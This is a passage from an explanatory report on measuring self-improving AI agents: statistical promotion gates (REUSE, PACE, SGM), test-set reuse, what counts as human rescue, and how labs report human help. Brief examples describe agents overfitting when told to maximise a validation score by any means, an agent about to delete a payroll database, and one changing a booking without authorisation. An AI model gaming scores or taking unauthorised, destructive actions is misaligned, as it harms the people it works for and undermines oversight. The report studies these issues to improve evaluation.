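4. The proposer learns only which candidate won, or that none did. It sees no scores and no results for individual tasks.

This restriction makes it possible to count everything that the proposer could have learned from the evaluation set. If p promotions have occurred before round t, there are C(t−1, p) ways to place them among the earlier rounds and K^p ways to choose the winners. Given the proposer's development data and random numbers, each of these histories leads to one particular set of K candidates, whatever the evaluation tasks are. The search is therefore equivalent to a long list of ordinary comparisons, and REUSE divides the permitted error α among all of them. Each comparison gets

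δ = α · w_t · v_p / (C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1))

where w_t = 1/[t(t+1)] and v_p = 1/[(p+1)(p+2)]. Over all possible values of t and p, each set of weights adds up to 1. The chance of even one false promotion in the whole run is then at most α, however long the run lasts. In the main experiment, half of δ goes to the sign test. The other half goes to a running lower bound on the agent's total improvement, which auditors can read but the proposer can't.

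With α = 0.05 and one candidate in round 1, both weights are one half, so δ is 0.0125 and the test must give a probability of 0.00625 or less. The 12-to-3 result fails, with 0.018, while 13 to 2 would pass, with 0.0037. In round 10, after two promotions and with eight candidates a round, δ is 0.05/(110 × 12 × 36 × 512), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the test must give a probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less. To pass, a candidate must win at least 30 tasks and lose none or, if the two agents differ on 100 tasks, win at least 80 of them.

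With forty bugs, the company would have no realistic chance of meeting that standard. A large evaluation set lasts much longer, because the required gain depends on the logarithm of δ. Sun and colleagues derive an approximation for the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect:

Δ = √(2d · ln(2/δ) / n)

where d is the share of tasks on which the two agents differ. The table applies the formula with d = 0.2, α = 0.05 and one candidate per test.

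| Stage of the run | 500 tasks | 2,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 6.4 points | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Tenth test, after two promotions | 10.8 points | 5.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Fiftieth test, after ten promotions | 17.7 points | 8.9 points | 4.0 points |

By the fiftieth test, a set of 500 tasks can detect only gains of 18 points or more. That makes it close to useless, because few single changes to an agent that has already improved ten times will add that much. A set of 10,000 tasks could still detect a gain of 4 points.

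The company can also use the budget more slowly by screening candidates on development tasks and testing only the most promising one on the evaluation set. Then K is 1, and t counts only the rounds that use that set.

### What REUSE achieved on forest data

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that learns from the Covertype data set to tell one type of forest cover from six others. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings. The researchers ran every promotion rule 30 times for each size of evaluation set. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 further examples that no rule could use. The table shows results with 2,000 evaluation examples.

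| Promotion rule | False promotions | All promotions | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain among the candidates | 75 | 390 | 7.04 |
| Largest gain, starting from one of the four best versions | 89 | 429 | 6.72 |
| Largest gain, with parents chosen as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 34 | 193 | 3.89 |
| Significance test at 5% for each candidate | 4 | 193 | 6.45 |
| The same test, with 5% shared equally among 1,600 comparisons | 0 | 38 | 2.35 |
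| REUSE | 0 | 97 | 7.02 |

The worst rule made false promotions 20.7% of the time, while REUSE made none in 97 promotions. If those promotions were independent, REUSE's true error rate could still be as high as 3%, by the formula for an unbroken run of successes.

REUSE did not produce a better final program than taking the largest gain (the difference was 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.25). Most false promotions did little damage, and later improvements made up for them. The benefit of REUSE was that each promotion could be trusted. Its worst promotion gained 1.20 points on the further examples, while the worst under the largest-gain rule lost 0.89.

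The error formula was only part of the reason for REUSE's high final gain. The researchers also let the proposer work on a draft using development data, and submitted the draft only when that data gave fairly strong evidence of a gain. The budget protects against errors, and this screening keeps it from blocking progress. In ten further runs, REUSE tested a candidate on the evaluation set only about four times per run. A variant that tested a candidate in every round also made no false promotions, but it made only 30 promotions in 30 runs.

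The researchers also checked whether the final test was still necessary after screening by weakening the screening so that more poor candidates got through. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no gain and accepted 47 others. Without the final test, there were six false promotions in ten runs. The final gains were again similar with and without the test.

These experiments changed the settings of a classifier, which can label thousands of examples in seconds, while an agent may need many minutes and several dollars for one task. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine's expensive runs tested each version on at most 200 tasks. Sun and colleagues leave tests on coding agents to future work, and the main obstacle will probably be the cost of a large enough evaluation set.

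### Cheaper gates and weaker guarantees

A simpler safeguard is to propose changes using one set of tasks and keep a change only if the score on a held-out set does not fall. This blocks most serious damage. If the agent's results before and after a harmful change differ on 15 held-out tasks, and the changed agent has an 80% chance of being the worse one on each, the change has about a 0.4% chance of passing. But a change with no effect on the agent's ability passes at least half the time, so over a long run this safeguard will let through many useless changes and some slightly harmful ones.

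*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces the simple comparison with a betting test. Each candidate starts with an imaginary stake of 1. The stake grows by half when the candidate solves a task that the current agent fails, and shrinks by half when the reverse happens. The loop adopts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the current agent, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty.

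The test can stop early because that limit holds however often anyone checks the stake. Eight straight wins are enough for adoption, since they bring the stake to 1.5⁸, or 25.6, which is above the threshold of 20. The order of the tasks can also decide the outcome. A record of 12 wins and 3 losses leaves a stake of 16.2, which is too low, but the candidate would already have been adopted if its stake had passed 20 earlier.

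ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models that revised their own prompts for school mathematics problems. In one experiment, no large improvement was available. A loop that kept every change that raised the score on 40 development problems adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those changes brought no gain on 120 other problems. PACE and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems each adopted fewer than one change per run. This suggests that most of the benefit came from requiring statistical evidence, and that PACE's betting method mainly reduced the number of evaluations needed.

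PACE limits the error for each candidate separately, so a loop that tries 100 useless candidates could adopt up to five of them on average. ZayxShawn says that this is not a guarantee for the whole run, and treats the effect of repeatedly using the same development problems as an empirical question.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does offer a guarantee for the whole run. Its method, SGM, can give the kth test an error level of α/[k(k+1)], so the levels add up to no more than α. SGM doesn't have to count histories because it requires new evidence for every test, drawn after the candidate is frozen. The table compares the levels when α is 0.05 and one candidate reaches each test.

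| Method | First test | Tenth test, after two promotions | What the limit covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 0.05 | 0.05 | Each candidate | Same development set |
| SGM | 0.025 | 0.00045 | The whole run | New for each test |
| REUSE | 0.0125 | 0.0000011 | The whole run | Same evaluation set |

At the tenth test, REUSE's level is 432 times lower than SGM's. That factor is the price of using the same tasks again.

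Wu and colleagues demonstrated SGM on an image classifier. For each test, they drew 25,000 images at random from a fixed pool, allowing repeats. In the first test, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the current version was right on 954, so SGM adopted the candidate. The second candidate had scored 0.43 points better on development data, but in the new draws only the candidate was right on 401 and only the current version was right on 405, so SGM rejected it. New draws from a fixed pool are valid evidence only about that pool. Evidence about other images, or about bugs that nobody has written yet, requires a new sample from outside the pool.

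A guarantee for the whole run also means missing some real improvements. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, a test with up to 512 observations detected a modest gain 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level SGM allowed for the tenth test. Across four simulated settings, at least one false adoption occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with SGM, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when each test used the 5% level. But SGM ended with lower performance than testing at 5% in all four settings, and nearly all the false adoptions it avoided were of changes that had no effect. If the company only wants a better agent and can undo a bad change, testing each candidate at 5% may be good enough. A guarantee for the whole run is more useful when the company has to defend every change it adopts to an auditor or a customer.

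### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

The history of machine learning gives some reason to think the theory is too pessimistic. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), models generally scored lower on the new sets, but repeated use of the old ones had caused little or no overfitting. One proposed explanation is that competing models often make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer independent attempts.

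*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) looked for the same pattern in research agents. An agent built on Claude Opus tried to improve models on eight data sets for up to several hundred rounds, and saw a validation score after each round. Scores on separate hidden data closely followed the validation scores on all eight data sets.

To find out why, the researchers had a language model describe each of the agent's best strategies in at most 32 tokens. They gave each description to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the validation data. A message that short cannot carry much information about individual validation examples. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. In another experiment, a searching agent that learned only whether each attempt had beaten its previous best did at least as well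 on hidden data as an agent that saw full scores. Useful strategies seem to be mostly familiar choices that need little detail from the validation set.

The agents did overfit when they had the validation examples themselves and instructions to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the hidden score. None of these 38 gaps remained when a new agent worked from a short description. This supports the explanation and is another reason to prevent the agent from accessing evaluation tasks.

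The findings of Bertran and colleagues and those of Sun and colleagues are compatible, because reusing an evaluation set can make many individual decisions unreliable while hardly distorting the overall result. In the Covertype experiment, the largest-gain rule made 75 false promotions with 2,000 evaluation examples, yet the final gain measured on the evaluation set was only 0.43 points too high.

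How safely an evaluation set can be reused depends heavily on its size. Bertran and colleagues used between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples for most of their data sets. For an agent that learns only whether it has improved, they prove an error limit of about 4.7 points at the seventh improvement, with 5,000 examples and up to 50 attempts. The same formula gives about 15 points for 500 tasks and 53 points for 40. A company testing an agent on 40 bugs can therefore take little reassurance from evidence that reuse did little harm to large image benchmarks.

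The company's safest course is to divide its tasks into three sets. The loop can use the first without limit. The company uses the second to decide whether to promote an agent, and the loop receives only those decisions. The company keeps the third sealed until it has frozen the final agent, then uses it once to compare that agent with the parent. This comparison needs no correction for earlier rounds, so a result of 12 to 3 would again count as significant at the 5% level. If the company changes the agent after seeing the result, the third set is no longer fresh for another test.

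### When the new task is of a different kind

All these guarantees apply only to the kind of task the evaluation set was drawn from. With 10,000 bugs from its invoicing program, the company could measure a gain on invoicing bugs very precisely and still not know whether the agent had improved at payroll software or tax letters. ZayxShawn notes that a gate cannot certify improvements that its development set does not cover, and Wu and colleagues say that a change in the distribution of tasks requires a new statistical argument.

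For a claim about unfamiliar kinds of work, the relevant sample size is the number of kinds tested. AIDE²'s weather test covered one kind, and running it with more seeds would not have increased that number. By the sign test, an agent only as good as its parent would still beat it on three out of three unrelated kinds of work with a probability of one in eight, and on five out of five with a probability of one in 32, or about 0.03. This assumes that the kinds tested are a random sample of all the work the claim covers. In practice, researchers choose kinds of work for which they can build and grade tasks, so the result may not hold for other kinds.

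## What counts as a human rescue

Counting successes requires deciding which ones to credit to the agent. The accounting company would find it easy to classify a run in which an engineer wrote the repair, or one that nobody touched, but many runs fall in between. Someone may approve a change to the database or restart a server, or the engineer who reads the results may keep the best of three attempts. Whether any of this was a rescue depends on when and how the person helped, and what would have happened without that help.

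### When people help

Some help comes before the test, inside the improvement loop. *Self-improving agents still need humans* (2026) describes the loop that the developers of goose, a coding agent, use to improve it. Goose compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same benchmark task and explains the difference. A person then reads several of these explanations, works out the general lesson, and asks goose to implement it. One lesson was that goose kept exploring until it ran out of turns, even when it had enough information to finish, so the team gave it a running count of turns. They keep a person at this step because they think an agent might otherwise write one narrow skill for each benchmark task.

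If a version of goose that was improved in this way solves a new task alone, nobody has rescued it. But a person chose the lessons that were meant to carry over to new tasks, so the success is weak evidence that the agent can generalise from its own failures.

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, has a scale for this kind of help. At level 1, people make every change. At level 2, the system suggests changes or supplies diagnoses, but people validate and apply the changes. The survey describes this level as only a precursor to self-improvement. At level 3, the system proposes, applies and validates changes by itself, but the mechanism that governs those changes stays fixed. At level 4, the system can also rewrite that mechanism within a bounded domain, and at level 5, its ability to improve carries over to many domains. Goose writes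 the code itself, but it fits level 2 best because a person decides what to change. AIDE² fits level 3 because its human-built outer agent stayed the same throughout the main run.

People designed all of these loops, but Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that self-improvement depends on who makes the decisions that shape the learning while it is under way. By that standard, the generalising in goose's loop counts as the person's contribution.

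People can also help an agent through the way they describe its task. If the brief is only "the payroll totals are wrong", the agent has to diagnose the fault itself. An engineer who names the faulty function has already done much of that work. The choice of task can help it too. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes a paper whose entire mathematical content came from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, without human intervention. The mathematicians gave Aletheia the general problem after an earlier model had solved a special case whose answer they already knew. They also wrote the final text, because they believe only people can be accountable for a paper.

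*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete record of human help during a run. The system spent about two weeks studying the surfaces of copper–zinc alloys and made 13,679 tool calls. People could not edit its files or give it unrecorded guidance, and the log shows 16 interventions: the initial specification, four technical corrections, two changes of goal, and nine approvals or decisions that the system had referred to a person. The specification came before the run, so only the other 15 count as interventions here, about one for every 900 tool calls.

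Even this record doesn't always make clear whether a person or the system deserves credit for a fix. The paper includes a "resume fix" in its discussion of human interventions, but elsewhere it describes the system itself tracing and repairing what appears to be the same fault. Perhaps a person noticed the problem and the system found the cause, but a count of interventions can't show who did which part.

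Finally, people can help after the agent has stopped. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level mathematics questions that mathematicians released in February 2026. No one intervened while they generated solutions. One version solved four problems and the other five, but the team reported six solved by choosing a preferred solution for each problem, and they acknowledge that this drew on their own expertise. The total also depends on how strictly one of the six solutions is graded. Five of seven experts accepted it, and none found an error, but they disagreed about how much detail a publishable proof needs.

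Choosing the best attempt changes the reported result, even though it doesn't change what the agent did. The "outcome" in the definition of an intervention therefore has to mean the reported result. Otherwise, an engineer could correct the agent's answer by hand after it finished and truthfully report a run without interventions.

### What the help consists of

Help given at the same moment can take very different forms. A person may supply information, such as which tax year the client meant, or make a decision, such as which of two repairs to use. A person may also take an action that the agent has no means or permission to take, such as plugging in a cable or signing in to a bank account. People also repair the environment, for example by freeing disk space.

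Information is the hardest of these to judge. A person can tell the agent what the client wants without undermining the claim that the agent can do the work, but telling it where the bug is may remove the hardest part of the work.

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 397 tasks for agents working with people, distinguishes three kinds of help. Clarification supplies missing information before the agent commits itself, feedback corrects something it has already produced, and control approves, blocks or takes over an action. GPT-4.1 simulated the people in the experiments. In one experiment, the researchers allowed only one kind of help at a time on tasks that an agent had failed alone. On tasks with an unstated requirement, clarification recovered 29% of the failures and feedback 17%. On tasks that needed repeated checking, clarification recovered 14% and feedback 31%.

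The amount of human help is a poor measure of how much it mattered. HAS-Bench's Human Intervention Rate is the human share of all the steps in a run. On research tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 53.3 points when the simulated person took 19.9% of the steps. On bargaining tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 solved nothing even though the simulated person took 93.7% of the steps. An engineer who types the name of the right file adds one step to a run of several hundred. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines an intervention as a stretch of time in which the person is in control and taking actions, so typing the file name might not count as one.

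### What would have happened without the help

Let Y₁ be the outcome of a run with human help and Y₀ the outcome the same run would have had without it, where 1 is success and 0 is failure. The help was a rescue if Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0.

Once the engineer has typed the file name, nobody can see what the agent would have done without help. It might have opened the right file by itself. The accounting company could be sure that fifteen of its runs would have failed without help only because that example is hypothetical.

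The company can get closer to an answer by saving the agent's complete state just before the help, then continuing from it many times with and without the help. Suppose 18 of 20 helped continuations succeed and 6 of 20 unaided ones do. Ignoring sampling error, the success rates are p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.3, and the share of continuations that the help rescues satisfies

p₁ − p₀ ≤ P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0) ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

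That puts the share between 60% and 70%, or between 67% and 78% of the helped successes. It is a range because the help may also have spoiled some runs that would have succeeded, and the two success rates do not show how many. The company could say that the original run was probably a rescue. It would have stronger evidence if all 20 unaided continuations failed, since the unaided success rate would then be at most 14%, with 95% confidence.

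Long runs make this impractical. The copper–zinc study used about 970 hours of GPU computing, and Fei and colleagues ran it once. They say they do not know how much results would vary between runs, so nobody can tell which of the 15 interventions were rescues.

HAS-Bench's Rescue Rate compares whole runs, which takes less work. The agent attempts each task alone and then again as an equal partner of the simulated person, and the rate is the share of solo failures that become successes. GPT-4.1's rate on the research tasks was 65.4% (17 of 26).

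The comparison has no control group in which the agent tried again without a person. Wu and colleagues used settings that reduce random variation, but the agent might still have succeeded at some failed tasks on another solo attempt. They also deliberately hid information from the agent in some tasks, so part of the rate reflects how they built the tasks.

The Rescue Rate also ignores tasks that the agent solves alone but fails with help. On the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 5 of 31 alone and 3 with the person's help. Its Rescue Rate was 7.7% because two of those three were tasks it had failed alone, so it must have failed four of the five tasks it had solved alone. In another experiment, more active help from the person rescued 27 tasks and broke 13. The researchers found that in the broken tasks, the person had stepped in too early or added distracting information.

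### Hard cases

**Approving a risky action.** A person who replies "yes" to an action the agent has chosen adds permission but no knowledge. But a reviewer who rejects two proposals and approves the third has helped to choose the solution. The company could test whether the reviewer helped in this way by running the agent in a safe copy of the system, with a script that always approves in place of the reviewer. If the agent succeeds as often with the script, the reviewer supplied only permission.

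**Passing a login or CAPTCHA.** An agent that stops at a login screen until someone enters a password has not worked unattended, even though entering the password does not do the agent's task. The company can avoid most of these cases by issuing passwords before the run. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of a website, is different because the site's owner wants a person there. If someone solves it for the agent, that is an intervention, and the run does not count as unattended.

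**Answering a question about an ambiguous brief.** A good contractor asks what the client wants, because only the client knows, but the answer may also explain how to do the work. FirstProof's organisers rule out human input of any mathematical idea or content, and any help in isolating the core of the problem. Feng and colleagues consider a case where a reviewer asks for clarification of a technical point and the agent then makes its proof more rigorous. They think this might still count as autonomous if the transcript is public and observers agree that the reviewer contributed no mathematics. They also point out that only an expert would know which point to ask about.

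*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) gives a real example of an ambiguous brief. The published problem was vague, and when the AI system Aristotle was announced to have produced a proof, nobody was sure what Paul Erdős had intended. The paper still credits Aristotle with solving the problem autonomously. That is reasonable if people settled only what the question meant, but choosing a meaning to suit the proof would have made the task easier.

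If a power cut crashes the server, the crash is unrelated to the agent's ability and could just as easily have hit the parent. But the agent may have caused a crash itself by filling the memory, and a restart may also free it from a mistaken line of thought. Restarting both agents automatically from the last saved state, under the same rule, avoids most of this problem. If a person chooses which runs to restart, that person is giving those runs extra attempts.

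**Fixing a broken grader.** When a grader rejects a correct answer, repairing it gives the agent credit it had already earned. But people usually look for faults in the grader after a disappointing result, so they may never notice a fault that let a wrong answer pass. As with the scoring script that AIDE² patched, the repair is fair only if the company regrades both agents. If the agent could see the grader's output while it worked, the company also has to repeat the runs.

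Typing only "continue" can count as a rescue, even though the word contains no information about the bug, because the person who types it has noticed that the agent stopped too soon. An agent that can't notice this itself will fail when nobody is watching. A script that sends "continue" after every stop, whether or not the work is finished, involves no such judgement, so it is part of the harness.

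**Stopping a harmful action.** A run should not count as an unaided success if a person had to stop the agent from doing harm, even if the agent then finishes the task itself. If the accounting agent is about to delete the payroll database and an engineer stops it, any later success depends on the engineer. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a driver halts an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of preschoolers passes, then lets the car finish. One could credit that parking to the car, since the driver only paused it. During a test, the engineer should step in without worrying about the score.

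**A human-written harness made for this task.** Using the harness is not an intervention, because everything in it existed before the run began. However, an engineer who knows the task can write the decisive hint into it in advance. Help can also be hidden unintentionally. In the copper–zinc study, the researchers turned each technical correction into a reusable skill, and the problem never came back. A second run with those skills would need fewer interventions but would still depend on what people contributed to the first. To test what the agent learned by itself, the company has to freeze the harness before anyone chooses the task, and give the parent any later additions too.

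### How existing schemes draw the line

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role of the user:

1. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent does most of the work.
4. An approver responds only when the agent is blocked, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action.
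5. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other way to affect the run.

They treat the level as a design choice separate from ability, so a level 5 agent may be bad at its job. To measure the level, they propose an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen target, a person gives the help an approver typically would in the next round, then the help a consultant would, and so on until the agent reaches the target. The level depends on the least help the agent needed to reach it.

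This at least checks whether the agent fails with less help, which assigning a level from a description of the agent does not. But each round also gives the agent another attempt. On a single task, an agent with a 40% chance of success in every round, with or without help, would fail the first round 60% of the time. If it then succeeded by luck in a later round, it would receive a lower level even though the help made no difference. Several attempts at each level would reduce this error.

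The Google DeepMind mathematicians propose two scales. One rates the AI's autonomy, from "primarily human" through "human-AI collaboration" to "essentially autonomous", and the other rates the importance of the result, from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. Keeping them separate prevents an impressive theorem from making the agent look more independent than it was. They also propose a *human-AI interaction card*, which lists each contribution in order and who made it. The FirstProof card shows that people supplied the problems word for word, Aletheia answered, people supplied a fixed prompt for checking and formatting, and a second model applied it. Readers who disagree with the label "autonomous" can use the card to reach their own conclusion.

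Researchers often disagree even about existing systems. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give The AI Scientist, a system that automates research from idea to paper, as an example of their highest level. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts it at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, because people still have to verify and accept its results. Scales also differ in how much human involvement their highest level allows. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) includes occasional human review and course correction, while *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) requires discovery without human intervention.

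A hypothetical run shows how much the verdicts can differ. For a month, the accounting company's loop has proposed, applied and validated changes to the agent without human help, under a fixed improvement mechanism. The company then gives the agent a new payroll bug. The agent fails alone, and fails again when a person only approves actions and supplies passwords. On the third attempt, a person approves a database change, types a password and, without being asked, points out that the agent is reading last year's tax table. The agent fixes the bug. The run has 200 steps, and a person performed three of them.

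| Scheme | What decides the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The least help with which the agent succeeded | Level 3: it needed a consultant |
| *HAS-Bench* | Whether it failed alone and succeeded with a person | A rescue, with a Human Intervention Rate of 1.5% |
| *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* | Who proposed, applied and validated the changes to the agent | Level 3: it improved itself without people |

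Two of the schemes give a rating of "level 3", but in one it means that the agent needed expert advice and in the other that it needed no one. Each scheme's result is correct for the part of the run it covers. A company that published only the last result would conceal the remark about the tax table. Under the definition used here, the run had three interventions, and the remark was probably a rescue. The two earlier failures support that judgement but can't prove it.

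### Why a ban on human contact is a poor rule

The company could avoid all these judgements by forbidding any contact during a run. That works well for FirstProof, where an agent can produce a whole proof from the problem statement and published mathematics, but badly when the agent has to act for someone else, because asking questions may be part of doing the job properly.

In one HAS-Bench task, a customer wants the cheapest flights on the day after the original booking. Working alone, the agent never asked about the cabin, kept the customer in business class and changed the booking without authorisation. When it could consult the customer, it learned that they wanted economy, got permission and made the right booking. If human help had been banned, the agent could have succeeded only by guessing the cabin and acting without permission.

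The benchmark has 35 tasks with actions that require a person's authorisation. When GPT-4.1 could ask for approval but had no other human help, it never took a protected action without permission. When it could only ask for information, it avoided unauthorised actions in 51% of the tasks. A test that banned requests for approval would penalise an agent for restraint that its owner wants.

An agent can also ask too often. HAS-Bench scores whether requests for authorisation are well timed and justified, and GPT-4.1 scored only 0.15 on coding tasks. Permission to ask therefore needs limits. Before the test, the accounting company could write down the client's preferences and the actions that need approval, and have someone answer questions only from that sheet. The improved agent and its parent would get the same answers to the same questions. Anything beyond the sheet, such as a remark about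 the tax table, would be recorded as an intervention.

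## How much help reported results contain, and how to score it

Once the accounting company has a log of interventions, it must decide how to count the runs in which someone helped. Developers who publish results for their own agents face the same choice, and they have handled it so differently that their numbers are hard to compare.

### OpenAI's intervention figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how the company's own researchers used coding agents over the previous six months. Of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one intervention. If agents succeeded at 40% of such tasks, for example, they would have succeeded without any intervention at fewer than 20%.

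Researchers delegated these tasks in the course of their work, not as a test, and an AI agent later classified how each had turned out. The analysis covers only tasks for which OpenAI could find a ground-truth outcome, and it excludes those whose outcome remained uncertain. The chart of success rates also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Excluding uncertain outcomes can change a success rate considerably. If a classifier found 30 successes, 30 failures and 40 unclear cases among 100 tasks, the published rate would be 50% with the unclear cases excluded, but the true rate could be from 30% to 70%.

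OpenAI counted successes that "involved" an intervention, but two press reports, Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, said the tasks "required" one. A run that received help might have succeeded without it. In the sentence before the figure, OpenAI wrote that agents still need significant human steering to succeed, which encourages the press's reading. That may well be true, but a count of interventions can't establish it. Researchers probably step in most often when a run is going badly, so helped runs could fail more often than others even if the help was useful.

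A follow-up in November with the same main title, *Research acceleration*, gives estimated success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. The rate also varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code to run finished models.

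The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed during those months, so the rise could reflect better choices about what to delegate as well as better agents. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and code for running models, with the success rates above. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents stayed the same.

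People may also have to correct an agent's work after a run without interventions. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

But flawed tasks or tools cause some failures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam adjusts OpenAI's success rates upwards because tasks may be ambiguous or unsolvable and the agents' tools may contain errors. Even after this adjustment, he estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Comparing an agent with its parent requires less adjustment, since an unsolvable task counts against both equally.

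### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic measures who does the work instead of how often it succeeds. Its R&D Automation Index, also published in September 2026, uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most here:

- **AL0.** AI has no part in the work.
- **AL3, "collaborates".** AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
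- **AL4, "leads".** AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5.** AI finds the problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without a person.

Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

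The 26% is therefore a share of supervised work, not a success rate or the share of tasks that Claude finished alone. A task could belong at AL4 whether the supervisor said nothing or corrected Claude twice. The Rundown AI describes a case where Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. The level would be the same whether the engineer's part was a formality or prevented a disaster.

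Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and weighted each task by the human working time it represents. Claude helped produce the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work by AI and the lack of a standard method. Slack messages can also leave out human help. If an engineer fixes something in two minutes and never mentions it, a model that rates the task from the messages would give Claude too much credit.

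Outsiders have begun to examine such internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's records and interviewed its staff. But METR was studying the pace of Anthropic's AI development, and the company redacted much of the evidence before publication.

### Problems with unpublished answers

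Researchers can track human help more closely when they set the problems themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors then judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

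These projects would score high on an index of who did the work, but the agents had no successes. Two failures are very little evidence about a success rate. By the formula for an unbroken run of results, an agent that succeeds 77% of the time would still fail both of two attempts about 5% of the time. The original authors may also have been stricter than other reviewers, since they had already chosen their own way to answer the question.

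FirstProof is the set of ten research-level mathematics problems that Aletheia attempted. Its organisers withheld their solutions until entrants had had a chance to try the problems, which prevented the AI systems from copying the answers but did not stop people from helping them. OpenAI entered an internal model and acknowledged limited human supervision. Its staff said they gave the model no mathematical ideas, but they asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, passed text between it and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems.

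Choosing the best attempt adds human judgement, as in Aletheia's entry, and so does deciding which proofs to expand. Neither entry included a weaker version of the same system with the same help, so the results are evidence of what people and AI can achieve together, but not of how much an improvement to the AI contributed.

### One set of runs, three gains

Suppose the accounting company runs both agents on forty new tasks, with an engineer who can help. The parent solves 14, one with help, and the improved agent solves 22, seven with help. Every run that receives help succeeds.

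| Outcome | Parent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Solved alone | 13 | 15 |
| Solved with help | 1 | 7 |
| Failed alone | 26 | 18 |

The company can count the helped runs as successes, leave them out, or count them as failures. Each choice gives a different gain.

| Treatment of helped runs | Parent | Improved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 14/40 = 35.0% | 22/40 = 55.0% | 20.0 points |
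| Drop | 13/39 = 33.3% | 15/33 = 45.5% | 12.1 points |
| Count as failures | 13/40 = 32.5% | 15/40 = 37.5% | 5.0 points |

The three gains differ because each rule assumes a different value for Y₀, the outcome a helped run would have had without help.

**Counting helped runs as successes** assumes that the agent would have solved all of them alone. This overstates its ability if any of those runs would have failed without help, and the overstatement is larger for the agent that received more help. If an engineer paid closer attention to the new agent than to the old one, the new agent could score higher even if the two were identical.

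**Counting them as failures** assumes that the agent would have solved none of them alone. This understates its ability if the engineer typed an answer that the agent was about to find. The bias again falls mainly on the agent that had more help, but here it makes the gain look smaller. The rule is still right for the narrow claim that an agent finished a certain share of the tasks without anyone stepping in.

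**Dropping them** in effect assumes that the agent would have solved the helped tasks as often as the others. For the improved agent, that means 45.5% of seven tasks, or about three. But engineers usually help when an agent is stuck, and agents get stuck on hard tasks. Removing those tasks leaves an easier test, which most benefits the agent that needed more help on hard tasks.

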